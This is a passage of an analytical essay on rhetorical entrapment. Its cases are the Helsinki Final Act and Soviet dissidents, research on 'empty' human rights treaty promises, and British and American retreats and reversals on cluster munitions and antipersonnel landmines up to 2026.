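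Thomas Risse goes further in the same debate, arguing that nobody can entrap a leader who rejects the legitimacy of an order and does not care what its members think. He adds that entrapment requires some agreement about what is true, because an audience that regards every statement as a lie will not be troubled by an inconsistency. But he points out that propaganda works only on people who still believe that truth exists, and that even autocrats have to justify themselves to somebody.

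Schimmelfennig replies that his theory requires speakers who want the community's respect, for whatever reason, and other people who hold them to account. It never required the speakers to be honest, and both Orbán and Erdoğan had publicly endorsed the rule of law in the past. He accepts that entrapment fails once leaders stop wanting the community's respect. Their opponents can then only appeal directly to the public at home.

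Leuffen asked whether the theory could also work in countries that are neither Western nor democratic. The contributors' cases all come from Europe and its neighbourhood, so they offer little evidence on this question. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is a better test, because Soviet leaders signed its human rights promises without sharing the values behind them.

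## The Helsinki Final Act and other insincere human rights promises

On 1 August 1975, the leaders of 35 countries signed the Helsinki Final Act after two years of negotiations known as the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). The signatories were the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and every other European state except Albania and Andorra. The Soviet government gained a declaration that Europe's frontiers were inviolable. In exchange it promised to respect human rights, but few people on either side expected it to keep that promise.

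### A promise in exchange for borders

The Soviet Union first proposed a European security treaty in 1954, hoping to stop West Germany from rearming inside NATO. *Towards a Pan-European Security* (Hotta, 2026) describes how Soviet aims narrowed after that attempt failed. By March 1969, the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, no longer tried to exclude the United States from a conference. It wanted Western governments to recognise the territorial and political status quo in Europe and to rule out changing it by force. Soviet leaders had in mind a general declaration with few specifics.

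*The CSCE and the End of the Cold War* (Badalassi and Snyder) reports that Western European governments accepted the idea on condition that the agenda also covered human rights, cultural exchange, contacts between people and the flow of information. Preparatory talks began in November 1972, and the UK Government's *Preparing for Helsinki* (2020) credits Western tactics there with getting human rights into the text. In *Russia and Europe* (1995), the chief Soviet negotiator, Kovalev, recalled his delegation's difficulties with Moscow over these concessions and called the act's Soviet supporters "renovationists", but by then he had some reason to present himself as an early reformer.

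The human rights promises are in Principle VII and Basket III of the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975). Principle VII commits governments to "respect human rights and fundamental freedoms" and confirms the individual's right "to know and act upon his rights". Basket III, the third group of topics, covers practical matters such as reuniting families, marriages across borders, travel and the working conditions of journalists. Most of these provisions set only a general duty. The closing pages also required each government to publish the text at home and "make it known as widely as possible", which was easier to check.

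Soviet leaders believed other principles protected them. Principle VI forbade intervention in affairs "falling within the domestic jurisdiction of another participating State", and Principle I let each state choose its own political system and laws. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko did not consider access to foreign newspapers or reunion with a foreign spouse a key question of international relations. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, told French president Georges Pompidou that if others raised such issues "with the intention to shake our social regime", he would answer "a strong 'no'".

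They also drew confidence from history. The Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* points out that Stalin had agreed to the Declaration of Liberated Europe in 1945, and its words had meant nothing in practice. Most Western observers in 1975 also thought that non-intervention would prevail if it conflicted with human rights, as LeBlanc (2002) recalled in a review of the political scientist Daniel Thomas's book *The Helsinki Effect*. Even US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger played down the human rights provisions.

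The wording protected Soviet leaders less than they supposed. The Final Act gave none of its ten principles priority and required governments to apply them all "equally and unreservedly". It called respect for human rights "an essential factor for the peace, justice and well-being" of nations, so a critic could argue that Soviet prisons were a matter of European security. It also committed governments to fulfil the United Nations (UN) covenants on human rights if they had ratified them, as the Soviet Union and its allies had.

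The Soviet Union also gained less than it appeared to. West Germany had already accepted the post-war borders in separate treaties, and the Final Act allowed frontiers to change "by peaceful means and by agreement". Hotta considers it an open question why the Soviet Union still insisted on a summit.

### What Western critics said

Many Americans did not want President Gerald Ford to go to Helsinki to sign the agreement. *Jerry, Don't Go* (Snyder, 2009), which takes its title from a Wall Street Journal editorial, reports that a sample of White House mail contained 558 letters against the agreement and 32 in favour. Ronald Reagan, then a former governor of California, said Ford's trip put "our stamp of approval on Russia's enslavement of the captive nations". Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator, called the agreement "one-sided", and the exiled Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn called Ford's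 position a "betrayal of Eastern Europe". In France, André Fontaine of *Le Monde* dismissed the document as a "diplomatic gadget which no one will read" (quoted in Baudet).

A minority saw a use for the declaration. The Los Angeles Times wrote in July 1975 that some people valued it as a code of conduct that Moscow could not ignore "without being called to account".

The critics were wrong that the Final Act recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, but right that it contained no penalty for breaking its human rights promises. Fontaine's prediction about readers proved wrong within weeks.

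### How citizens used the text

Soviet newspapers printed the whole Final Act in August 1975. Until then, the government had published its human rights agreements only in small special editions, and many readers now learned for the first time that it had any such obligations. Alexeyeva, a founder of the Moscow Helsinki Group, suggests in her history *The Human Rights Movement During Detente* (1984) that the leaders wanted to boast of a diplomatic success and thought the human rights movement was finished. A simpler explanation is that the Final Act required signatories to publish it, although the government could probably have limited its circulation, as it had with earlier agreements. Readers soon began citing the Final Act when officials refused them something they badly needed.

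Most experienced dissidents were unimpressed, because they considered the Final Act weaker than the UN covenants. Yuri Orlov, a physicist, saw a practical advantage in it. Activists had appealed to the UN for years without getting an answer. The Final Act had 34 other signatories, and each had grounds to complain because the Act treated human rights as a condition of peace. Orlov also relied on his reading of the Act as an appeal to citizens to help carry it out, although the text says only that "organizations and persons have a relevant and positive role to play" in cooperation between states.

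Orlov announced the Moscow Helsinki Group on 12 May 1976, at a press conference called by the physicist Andrei Sakharov. Its 11 founders collected complaints from citizens and sent reports of them to the governments that had signed the Final Act. An early report described how officials took children from Baptist and Adventist families who had given them religious instruction. Foreign radio stations broadcast the story to millions of Soviet listeners. Similar groups formed in Ukraine on 9 November 1976, in Lithuania on 1 December, in Georgia on 14 January 1977 and in Armenia on 1 April.

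The group Charter 77 appeared in Czechoslovakia on 1 January 1977, with the playwright Václav Havel among its spokespersons. It based its demands on the country's constitution and the human rights agreements the government had signed.

The dissidents also gained an ally in Millicent Fenwick, a Republican congresswoman who met Orlov in Moscow soon after the Helsinki summit and then proposed a commission to promote compliance with the Final Act. Congress created the commission, usually called the US Helsinki Commission, in 1976, with six members from each house and one each from the Departments of State, Defense and Commerce. Americans could also cite the agreement against their own government. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, the country's leading civil rights organisation, and campaigners for more liberal immigration laws both used American participation in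 the CSCE to press for action at home.

The signatories had agreed to meet again to review how they were carrying out the Final Act, and these reviews gave the monitoring groups deadlines. The Moscow group prepared 26 documents for the first review, which opened in Belgrade on 4 October 1977. American delegates accused the Soviet Union of violating the human rights provisions, but Western European governments could not agree to support them. Even so, Alexeyeva considers Belgrade a breakthrough, because governments had never before accused the Soviet Union of human rights violations at an official international meeting, let alone with evidence from its own citizens. The group had prepared 138 documents by the start of the second review, which ran in Madrid from November 1980 to 1983. At the third, held in Vienna from 1986 to 1989, the governments admitted non-governmental organisations to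 the official discussions.

### Repression after Helsinki

The KGB, the Soviet security service, had decided how to treat dissidents before the Moscow group existed. In December 1975 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told the Politburo that the country held 860 political prisoners and that between 1971 and 1974, 63,108 people had received "prophylactic treatment", a euphemism for official warnings and pressure. The National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016), a collection of Soviet and American documents, shows that he wanted to keep jailing dissidents regardless of foreign attention.

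The authorities threatened Orlov three days after he announced the group, but arrested no members for nine months. Alexeyeva thinks they hesitated because persecuting such a group would openly violate an agreement from which they hoped to benefit. Andropov's reports give her view some support. He accused the members of casting doubt on Soviet sincerity about Helsinki, and in November 1976 he told the party leadership about measures to "compromise" them and end their "hostile activities", according to a document published by the National Security Archive.

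The police arrested Orlov and Alexander Ginzburg in February 1977 and Anatoly Shcharansky in March. By the end of 1978 they had arrested 15 members of the five Soviet groups. A court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five years of internal exile. New members kept the Moscow group going until a larger wave of arrests began in 1980, the year the authorities sent Sakharov into internal exile. In 1982 the few members still free disbanded the group. The CIA concluded in 1985 that "open human rights activity and nationalist dissent have been effectively repressed".

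For about a decade, critics exposed the Soviet government without entrapping it. In Alexeyeva's view, the government had to lose either prestige in the West or control over its citizens, and it "preferred to sacrifice its prestige". Complying would have done a one-party state more damage than any embarrassment could.

Smaller demands sometimes succeeded. In January 1977, a few activists formed a commission to investigate the confinement of dissidents in psychiatric hospitals. They publicised individual cases and won the release of several patients. That year an international congress of psychiatrists in Honolulu condemned the Soviet Union, partly on the commission's evidence. Aleksandr Voloshanovich, a psychiatrist who advised the commission, examined 27 people confined for political reasons and found no medical grounds for treating any of them. After he announced this in August 1978, the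 official Soviet psychiatric society investigated his cases, and hospitals released a few of the patients. The government could free a few people without endangering its power, and Soviet psychiatrists probably cared what foreign colleagues thought of them. The authorities then forced Voloshanovich to emigrate, and in February 1981 they arrested the last member of the commission.

### Did Helsinki help to end communist rule?

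*The Helsinki Effect* (Thomas, 2001) argues that, despite this repression, the Final Act contributed directly to the fall of communism. In Thomas's account, it made human rights a lasting subject of East-West relations and gave scattered opposition movements a common platform. One-party rule became harder to sustain, and the changes of 1989 were largely peaceful. *KSZE-Prozess und Perestroika in der Sowjetunion* (von Saal, 2014) supports much of this argument, finding that the Kremlin underestimated the Final Act and that the Act exposed it to growing pressure for democratisation.

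There is good evidence that the Final Act gave Soviet dissidents a common platform. In 1968, 70% of the Soviet citizens who signed protests against political trials lived in Moscow, and most were liberal intellectuals. In 1977 and 1978, 73% of those who signed protests against the arrests of Moscow Helsinki Group members lived outside Moscow, where signing was more dangerous. Many came from religious or national movements that had previously had little to do with each other.

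The main objection is that dissidents were too weak to bring down a government. Edward Lucas, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, notes that they seriously challenged communist rule only in Poland, where the government imposed martial law in December 1981. By 1984, almost every notable Soviet dissident was in prison or exile. Lucas attributes the collapse to economic, political and moral decay, together with pressure from Reagan and British prime minister Margaret Thatcher. His article is a polemic against liberals who, he thinks, exaggerate Helsinki's importance to avoid crediting conservatives, but the CIA also judged the dissidents to be weak.

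Bencsik (2025) adds that governments suppressed the protests after Helsinki fairly easily, except for governments that were in debt. Those that needed Western loans had more to lose from a bad reputation. Shaming may have worked on them only because it could make creditors less willing to lend.

Others emphasise the choices of Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. The Final Act had also bound his predecessors, who still imprisoned dissidents. Gorbachev's early concessions also involved ordinary bargaining. He released Orlov to the United States in 1986 in a deal that settled a spy scandal before his summit with Reagan in Reykjavik. Supporters of Thomas's view can reply that the Final Act helped Gorbachev at home, because he could present his reforms as carrying out what the Soviet Union had already signed. That would have made reform easier for a leader who already wanted it,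 but it would not show that the Final Act could compel an unwilling one.

Historians have raised a more basic objection, which is that Thomas assumes human rights entered the communist world from the West. Richardson-Little, Dietz and Mark show in *New Perspectives on Socialism and Human Rights in East Central Europe* that communist states had developed their own language of rights long before 1975. In East Germany, the lawyer Bernhard Graefrath argued in 1956 that the self-determination of peoples was the "most basic human right". By the 1960s, communist governments officially claimed to protect all human rights, including political freedoms, better than capitalist countries did. They ratified both UN human rights covenants between 1970 and 1975, whereas the United States did not ratify the covenant on political rights until 1992 and never ratified the one on economic and social rights.

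This history weakens the claim that the Final Act was decisive. East Germans could quote rights that the state had proclaimed, and a civil code passed in the 1970s encouraged them to assert their rights against one another and eventually against officials. In Poland, activists who approached factory workers in 1976 avoided human rights language and talked about workplace problems instead. East Germany's dissident human rights movement appeared only in the 1980s, so the Final Act alone cannot have been enough to produce it.

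The same history makes it harder to call the Helsinki promises insincere, because officials who believed that socialism had already fulfilled human rights could sign without intending to deceive anyone. Their doctrine also let them avoid the commitments by reinterpreting rights as inseparable from duties to the state, a link that Poland wrote into its constitution in 1976. However, the doctrine was a risky defence because it gave citizens more official statements to quote. In the 1980s, communist officials planned an international socialist declaration of human rights as propaganda, but reformers within the ruling parties turned the project into an argument for democratisation.

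The early steps in Thomas's causal chain are well documented. Diplomatic records show that the Soviet Union accepted human rights language in exchange for recognition of Europe's postwar borders, and the monitoring groups cited the Final Act in their founding statements. KGB reports show that the groups alarmed the authorities. The claim that this alarm delayed the first arrests is an inference, although a reasonable one.

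The later steps are much less certain. Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who later became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, wrote in his diary that he was astonished by the scale of repression in the figures Andropov presented in 1975. This is suggestive, but the scale might have shocked him even without the Helsinki agreement. Nobody can separate the Final Act's effect on the events of 1989 from those of debt, economic decline and Gorbachev's refusal to rule as his predecessors had.

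### Tactical concessions as a stage

Political scientists have tried to generalise from cases of this kind. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink compared human rights campaigns in several regions in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), and they described a "spiral model" with five phases:

1. **Repression.** The government abuses its citizens, and activists struggle to get information out.
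2. **Denial.** Foreign critics take up the issue, and the government rejects their complaints as interference in its internal affairs.
3. **Tactical concessions.** The government releases some prisoners or makes a promise in order to quiet the critics.
4. **Prescriptive status.** The government accepts the norm in its laws and in treaties, and no longer disputes that it applies.
5. **Rule-consistent behaviour.** The government usually follows the norm in practice.

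The "boomerang pattern" moves a country through the phases. Citizens who cannot influence their own government send information to allies abroad, who persuade other governments to put pressure on it. The Moscow group's reports to Belgrade followed this pattern almost exactly.

Insincere statements matter most in the third phase. A government that makes a tactical concession has not changed its mind, and it usually expects to remain in control. But the concession gives activists room to organise, and once officials have answered criticism in the language of human rights, they find it harder to return to outright denial. In the model, progress can still fail at this point, because a frightened government may crack down again.

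The Soviet Union fits the model only roughly. It accepted the norm in treaties and at Helsinki before it stopped treating complaints as interference, and its harshest repression of the monitoring groups came after its most important concession. Case studies also tend to focus on countries with active campaigns, which makes it hard to judge how often a promise has no effect.

### Empty promises in 153 countries

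*Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) examined what usually follows a human rights promise, using data on 153 states from 1976 to 1999. It scored each state annually from 1 (systematic repression) to 5 (political imprisonment, torture and political murder are rare), based mainly on the US State Department's annual human rights reports. It counted how many of six core UN human rights treaties each state had ratified, including the covenants and the convention against torture. It also counted the international non-governmental organisations (INGOs) to which each state's citizens belonged, as a measure of the state's links with activists abroad.

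In simplified form, their model was

score this year = a + b₁ × score last year + b₂ × treaties ratified + b₃ × INGO memberships + controls + error

The controls were national wealth, trade, democracy and population. Because the scores are ranked categories, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui used ordered probit, which estimates how likely a state is to fall into each category. A positive b₂ would mean that states with more ratifications treated their citizens better.

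They estimated b₂ at −0.069, so ratification was associated with more repression. The estimate for INGO memberships was positive, so links to foreign activists were associated with less repression. The following table shows their predicted chance that an otherwise average state would fall into the middle category, "widespread repression". States with strong links have more INGO memberships than three-quarters of the sample.

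| Type of state | INGO links | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | None | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy | Strong | 24% | 37% |
| Democracy | None | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy | Strong | 14% | 26% |

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui describe a "paradox of empty promises". Governments can ratify a human rights treaty for show because the UN committees that monitor it cannot punish them, and looking respectable may even shield them from criticism. But as more governments ratify, the norm gains authority, and activists use that authority against governments whether or not they have ratified. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite Thomas's work on Helsinki as a similar argument.

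The finding that treaties had a harmful effect is less secure than the INGO finding. When the model allowed for changes affecting all countries in a given year, the treaty estimate shrank to −0.034 and was no longer statistically significant, whereas the INGO estimate remained significant. The paper also acknowledges that it cannot determine whether ratification encouraged repression or simply failed to stop governments that were already becoming more violent. The INGO result has a similar weakness, because governments that are becoming more tolerant may let their citizens join more organisations. Controlling for democracy and past repression only partly solves this problem.

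Ratification may also attract attention, so that reports reveal more abuse even if the amount has not increased. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui tested this by comparing what the State Department wrote about torture in 15 randomly chosen countries three years before and three years after each ratified the torture convention. They found no systematic change. But by their own figures, the passages on torture had grown longer for 11 of the 14 countries that had ratified, which casts some doubt on that finding. The reports may have been growing longer for every country, but that would make scores from different years harder to compare.

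The political scientist Christopher Fariss developed this criticism in 2014. He argued that monitors had looked harder for abuses and applied stricter standards over time, so a government whose conduct had not changed would have scored worse in 1999 than in 1976. After correcting for this, he found that human rights had improved since the early 1980s and that ratifying the torture convention was associated with better treatment.

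Other research suggests that the effect of a promise depends on who can use it. In *Justice Lost* (2007), Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui describe Beth Simmons's finding that legal commitments matter most in countries that have experienced democratic accountability and whose citizens refuse to let the government turn back. Eric Neumayer found in 2005 that treaties helped more where democracy was stronger or citizens had more links with international organisations. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui studied the most repressive governments and found that treaties mostly made no difference to them, even many years later.

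These studies concern binding UN treaties, whereas the Final Act was a political agreement that no court could enforce. They still make it unlikely that signing the Final Act by itself improved Soviet conduct.

### Why Helsinki gave critics more to work with

The Soviet Union had already accepted stronger human rights language in the UN covenants, with little effect, so the Helsinki Final Act's greater effect came partly from how governments produced the text. Soviet diplomats had bargained over it for two years, and Brezhnev had signed it in front of the other leaders, so he could hardly claim afterwards that foreigners had imposed it or that he had misunderstood it.

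The exchange of concessions made the human rights promises harder to disown. Moscow wanted Western governments to treat the clauses on frontiers as permanent, and the Final Act gave every principle equal weight. If Soviet officials called the human rights clauses meaningless, they invited others to say the same about the frontier clauses. This gave the West only limited leverage, because no Western government was going to challenge the borders by force. But it helps explain why Soviet officials claimed to be complying rather than openly repudiating the agreement.

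Earlier appeals to the UN had failed because nobody had to reply, but at the review meetings in Belgrade and Madrid, Soviet diplomats had to sit through the complaints. They could not easily boycott a process that their own government had proposed. Because there were several meetings, Western governments that had declined to support the American accusations in 1977 could support them later.

None of this would have produced evidence without citizens willing to go to prison. Western diplomats could not have discovered on their own that officials in distant provinces were removing children from Baptist families. Orlov spent seven years in labour camps and then was in internal exile until his release in 1986. Four years later, the supreme court of Soviet Russia annulled his conviction, ruling that criticising officials for breaking international human rights agreements was not a crime.

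## Cluster munitions and landmines: entrapment where national security is at stake

After Helsinki, Soviet leaders sometimes released a prisoner to quiet their critics, but they refused any concession that endangered their hold on power. Democratic governments can be just as stubborn about weapons their armed forces want to keep. Ministers can plead military necessity and keep much of the evidence secret. Yet Britain renounced its cluster munitions in 2008, and in 2014 the United States renounced nearly all use of antipersonnel landmines. Political scientists have explained both decisions as cases of rhetorical entrapment.

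An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person touches it or comes close. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some submunitions fail to explode on landing and, much like mines, can kill civilians years after a war. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans antipersonnel mines but not the larger mines meant for vehicles. The Convention on Cluster Munitions followed in 2008.

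### How Britain gave up its cluster munitions

Britain joined the talks on a cluster munition ban intending to weaken it, but eventually gave up all its cluster munitions. In a 2016 study based on interviews with participants and documents from the time, the political scientist Margarita Petrova attributes this change partly to entrapment and partly to "normative enticement", the offer of praise to a government that changes sides.

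The structure of the talks on cluster munitions denied Britain a veto. Norway had copied an approach that Canada used for landmines. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), UN talks on landmines had produced little because every state had to agree, so in October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later and sign a complete ban. UN talks on cluster munitions stalled in November 2006. At a conference in Oslo the following February, 46 governments promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians".

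Britain endorsed the promise, and the wording suited it because officials could argue that only older weapons caused unacceptable harm. But from then on, Britain could influence the definition only by staying in talks whose stated purpose was a ban. To negotiate at the final conference in Dublin, governments first had to endorse another declaration, drawn up in Wellington in February 2008. In Dublin, a two-thirds majority could outvote the rest.

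British ministers had also given their critics arguments. Britain prominently supported the landmine ban, and in November 2006 the press published a leaked letter in which Hilary Benn, the international development secretary, told colleagues that this support was hard to reconcile with defending cluster munitions. The government responded by distinguishing "dumb" cluster munitions from "smart" ones. In March 2007 it withdrew two older types from service because of the danger to civilians. It kept a helicopter-fired rocket and an artillery shell whose submunitions, called M85s, were designed to destroy themselves if they failed to explode on impact.

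This distinction committed Britain to a standard that outsiders could check. Campaigners only had to show that the remaining submunitions were unreliable too. Israel had fired M85s into southern Lebanon in 2006, and clearance teams were still finding them. In December 2007 Norwegian People's Aid, a mine clearance charity, published a study with Norwegian defence researchers and a British bomb disposal expert. It estimated that about 10% of the M85s had failed in Lebanon, compared with about 1% in tests. The helicopter rocket was also an embarrassment, because officials had listed it as a cluster munition in 2006 and then argued in 2007 that it wasn't one, since each rocket held only nine submunitions.

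Meanwhile, the burden of proof moved from the campaigners to the governments. Borrie (2009), in *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the treaty, named his chapter on the months after Oslo for this shift. Before, campaigners had to prove that a particular weapon did excessive harm. The draft treaty now covered cluster munitions as a category, and any government that wanted an exemption had to show that its weapon deserved one. Britain relied on test results, while clearance workers and campaigners had the evidence from battlefields. Borrie, who worked at a UN research institute, adds that money from Norway and other governments for independent research helped change the terms of the debate.

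The prospect of praise made the last step easier. Britain had received little credit for withdrawing its oldest cluster munitions, because critics immediately asked about the others, but if it gave them all up it could present itself as a leader of the ban. Several retired senior officers had just called for a complete withdrawal in a letter to *The Times*, which gave Prime Minister Gordon Brown some protection against the charge of neglecting defence. On 28 May 2008, during the Dublin conference, Brown announced that Britain would withdraw all its remaining cluster munitions. Two days later, 107 governments adopted the treaty.

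Petrova's interviews and documents are better evidence of motive than public speeches, but participants have reasons to slant their accounts. Campaigners benefit from overstating their influence, and officials may prefer to describe a retreat as principled. Borrie's history draws on more than 90 interviews, but Norway paid for it and Borrie attended many of the meetings. Critics of the ban provide a check on these accounts. Verdirame, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a paper for the British think tank Policy Exchange, urge Britain to reconsider both treaties. They too regard Brown's support as decisive, and report that he overrode intense opposition from the United States and the British armed forces.

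Britain obtained some concessions. The treaty exempts certain advanced weapons that carry a few large submunitions, each able to find a single target. It also lets members fight alongside allies who still use cluster munitions. The United States, Britain's most important ally, kept the weapons that Britain gave up. American diplomatic cables leaked in 2010 showed British officials discussing how the United States could go on storing them on British territory for a time.

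### American landmine policy from Clinton to Obama

The United States never joined the Ottawa Treaty, but it adopted almost all of the treaty's rules over about two decades. The political scientist Adam Bower traced this policy over 25 years and found that each administration, to reduce criticism, accepted a little more of its critics' description of mines as a humanitarian problem. The armed forces then looked for alternatives and adjusted their training and purchases, which made the next concession easier.

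Bill Clinton made the first definite statement at the UN General Assembly in 1994, when he called for "the eventual elimination" of antipersonnel mines. *Undermining Norms*, a 2021 Just Security article that Bower co-wrote, describes how Clinton's diplomats then tried to protect American mines during the treaty talks and refused to sign the resulting treaty. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, Clinton later set 2006 as the date for joining, provided the Pentagon had found alternatives.

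In 2004 George W. Bush rejected the ban on landmines, arguing in defence of American mines that modern ones were "non-persistent", meaning that they destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. But in making this argument he accepted that mines which stay live indefinitely were unacceptable. *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention* (Groves and Bromund, 2010), a paper otherwise hostile to the treaty, notes that his policy ended the use of persistent mines after 2010.

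In 2009 Barack Obama's administration at first announced that it would keep Bush's policy, then promised a fuller review after a public outcry. After the review, the United States announced in June 2014 that it would stop producing and acquiring antipersonnel mines, Just Security reported. The announcement came on the final day of a conference in Mozambique to review the Ottawa Treaty. In September the United States added that it would not use the mines outside the Korean Peninsula and would destroy any it did not need there. DoD News (2014) quoted the White House's aim of finding solutions that would "ultimately allow us to accede to the Ottawa Convention".

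Three of the four conditions for entrapment were present. Clinton had made a public commitment, campaigners and senators kept invoking it, and the United States wanted credit for humanitarian leadership, partly as the largest donor to mine clearance. The fourth condition was only partly met, because each president could reduce the pressure with concessions short of joining the treaty and cite Korea as a respectable reason to go no further. By 2021, however, the United States controlled no minefields anywhere. South Korean forces were responsible for those along the border with North Korea, so it was difficult to explain why those minefields prevented the United States from joining.

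### Had the weapons lost their military value?

The main rival explanation is that both governments gave up weapons they no longer needed. A good deal of evidence supports this for American mines. FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobby group in Washington, quotes the retired Marine commandant Alfred Gray saying in 1995 that "we kill more Americans with our own mines than we do anyone else". Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that the Pentagon had supplied no evidence that American mines had any effect in the 1991 Gulf War. Good Authority's *The Trump administration approved the U.S. use of land mines* adds that American commanders in that war were reluctant to use them, and that a 1996 Red Cross study found no conflict in which mines had played a major part in the outcome.

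Senior officers still wanted to keep the option of using antipersonnel mines. The Heritage Foundation's *The Trump Administration Is Right to Correct U.S. Landmine Policy* quotes General Martin Dempsey, then the highest-ranking American officer, calling them "an important tool" in March 2014, three months before Obama announced his restrictions. The United States had also spent over $2 billion since the late 1990s on research into alternatives, and it is unlikely to have spent that much to replace something useless. It seems more plausible that the armed forces still wanted to block enemy movement but no longer wanted to justify using mines to do it.

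In January 2020, Donald Trump's first administration allowed the use of non-persistent mines anywhere in the world. Bower had predicted that Trump would leave Obama's policy alone because mines had become so marginal to American training and planning, and he acknowledges in the Just Security article that he was wrong. But by mid-2021 he and his co-author had found no sign that American forces had used or bought any mines. They take this as evidence that the norm had taken hold. It fits the rival explanation equally well, because an army that sees no need for mines wouldn't use or buy them either.

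In the British case, the weapons' loss of military value explains the early concessions better than the final one. The types withdrawn in 2007 were old, but Britain defended the other two until the last week of the Dublin talks. If ministers had thought those two worthless, they could have given them up earlier and been praised sooner. A better alternative explanation, suggested by Verdirame and colleagues, is that European governments renounced these weapons because they expected to rely on American ones in a major war. This explains both why the military objected and why Brown was able to overrule it.

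The war in Ukraine showed that neither weapon was obsolete. Verdirame and colleagues credit dense minefields with helping Russia to hold its lines against Ukraine's offensive in 2023 and helping Ukraine to give up ground slowly. They also cite an estimate that Ukraine has inflicted more than 300,000 casualties with cluster munitions, but the figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Both weapons had been of little use to Britain and the United States in Iraq and Afghanistan, where their armies were fighting insurgents for much of the time. They were more useful against a large army advancing on foot and in vehicles. Their value therefore depended on the kind of war governments expected to fight, and in 2008 and 2014 few Western governments expected a war like the one in Ukraine.

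### American reversals and transfers to Ukraine

The first reversal came in 2017, when Trump abandoned a policy under which the United States would have stopped using its unreliable cluster munitions and destroyed its stocks of them, according to Army Technology. The landmine decision of 2020 followed a review that the Pentagon had finished in 2018 but not announced. Bower and his co-author think the secrecy shows that officials expected an outcry. The secrecy is reasonable evidence that officials still cared about their audience, although a change of defence secretary could also explain some of the delay.

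As a presidential candidate, Joe Biden called the 2020 decision "reckless" and promised to undo it. In April 2021 a Pentagon official indicated that the new administration would keep Trump's policy. Critics quoted Biden's promise, and his UN ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, soon announced a review. In June 2022 Biden restored most of Obama's policy. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘No more mines in the U.S. military,’ White House says*, a State Department official described this as honouring his commitment as a candidate. Russia had already invaded Ukraine, but American forces were not fighting there, and Biden gave up no mines that they were using.

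The Biden administration's statements about cluster munitions constrained it less. In March 2022 Thomas-Greenfield told the General Assembly that these weapons had "no place on the battlefield". Her office then amended the transcript so that the objection covered only their use against civilians. In July 2023, with Ukraine running short of artillery shells, Biden agreed to send it American cluster munitions, which he called a very difficult decision. Journalists and members of Congress quoted the earlier criticism of Russia back at his officials. Several allies, including Britain, distanced themselves from the decision, but the House of Representatives voted 276 to 147 against blocking the transfers.

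The landmine promise was more exact. The Forum on the Arms Trade's *U.S. Landmine Policy* reproduces the 2022 text, in which the United States promised to "not assist, encourage, or induce anyone" outside Korea to break the Ottawa Treaty's rules. In November 2024 Biden approved the delivery of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that a second delivery followed twelve days later. The transfer broke a 32-year American moratorium on exports, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearbook of the campaign against mines. Officials responded that the mines were non-persistent and that Ukraine needed them against Russian infantry.

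On 2 December 2025 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, wrote in an internal memo that Trump had rescinded Biden's policy. The memo from the Department of War (2025), the renamed Department of Defense, sets no geographic limits on landmines and lets regional commanders authorise them. Hegseth ordered a policy review within 90 days and issued interim rules to apply until he signed a new policy. The memo became public only when *The Washington Post* reported it on 19 December. Amnesty International USA protested that the change would weaken the worldwide prohibition and make the United States and its partners less safe.

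The interim rules keep some of the older concessions. American forces still may not use persistent mines, every activated mine must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days, and commanders may authorise mines only "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". Bush's concession of 2004 has therefore survived two reversals by Trump. One reason is that it hardly constrains the armed forces, which had already removed persistent mines from their operational stocks. Obama's and Biden's restrictions would have limited what commanders could do with the mines they still had. FCNL's *Understanding Landmines* mentions reports that American forces scattered anti-tank mines in Iran in March 2026. The Ottawa Treaty would not have forbidden this.

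These reversals mostly drew criticism. No ally is known to have punished the United States for them, and no president lost a vote in Congress that would have stopped one. Less visibly, they weakened the American case against Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. Even before the United States transferred mines in November 2024, CNA's *The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* (2024), an analysis from an American research organisation, asked what the country could say about Russian mines while it stayed outside the treaty. The transfer weakened its case further.

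### The European withdrawals

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its defence minister, Dovilė Šakalienė, called the decision a "strategic message that we are prepared to use absolutely everything". Later that month the three Baltic states and Poland announced that they would leave the Ottawa Treaty, and Finland soon joined them. They wanted every available tool to deter Russian aggression, according to Stohl's *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*.

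These governments had made a binding legal promise, which is normally harder to abandon than a speech. The Ottawa Treaty lets a member leave six months after giving notice, but a member that is in an armed conflict when the six months end remains bound until the conflict is over. A government that feared an invasion therefore had reason to leave early. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026.

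Ukraine could not leave the treaty this way because it was already at war, so it declared that it had "suspended" the treaty until the war ended. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension, since members promise "never under any circumstances" to use antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor found signs that Ukraine had used them, but no government appears to have reduced its support for Ukraine as a result.

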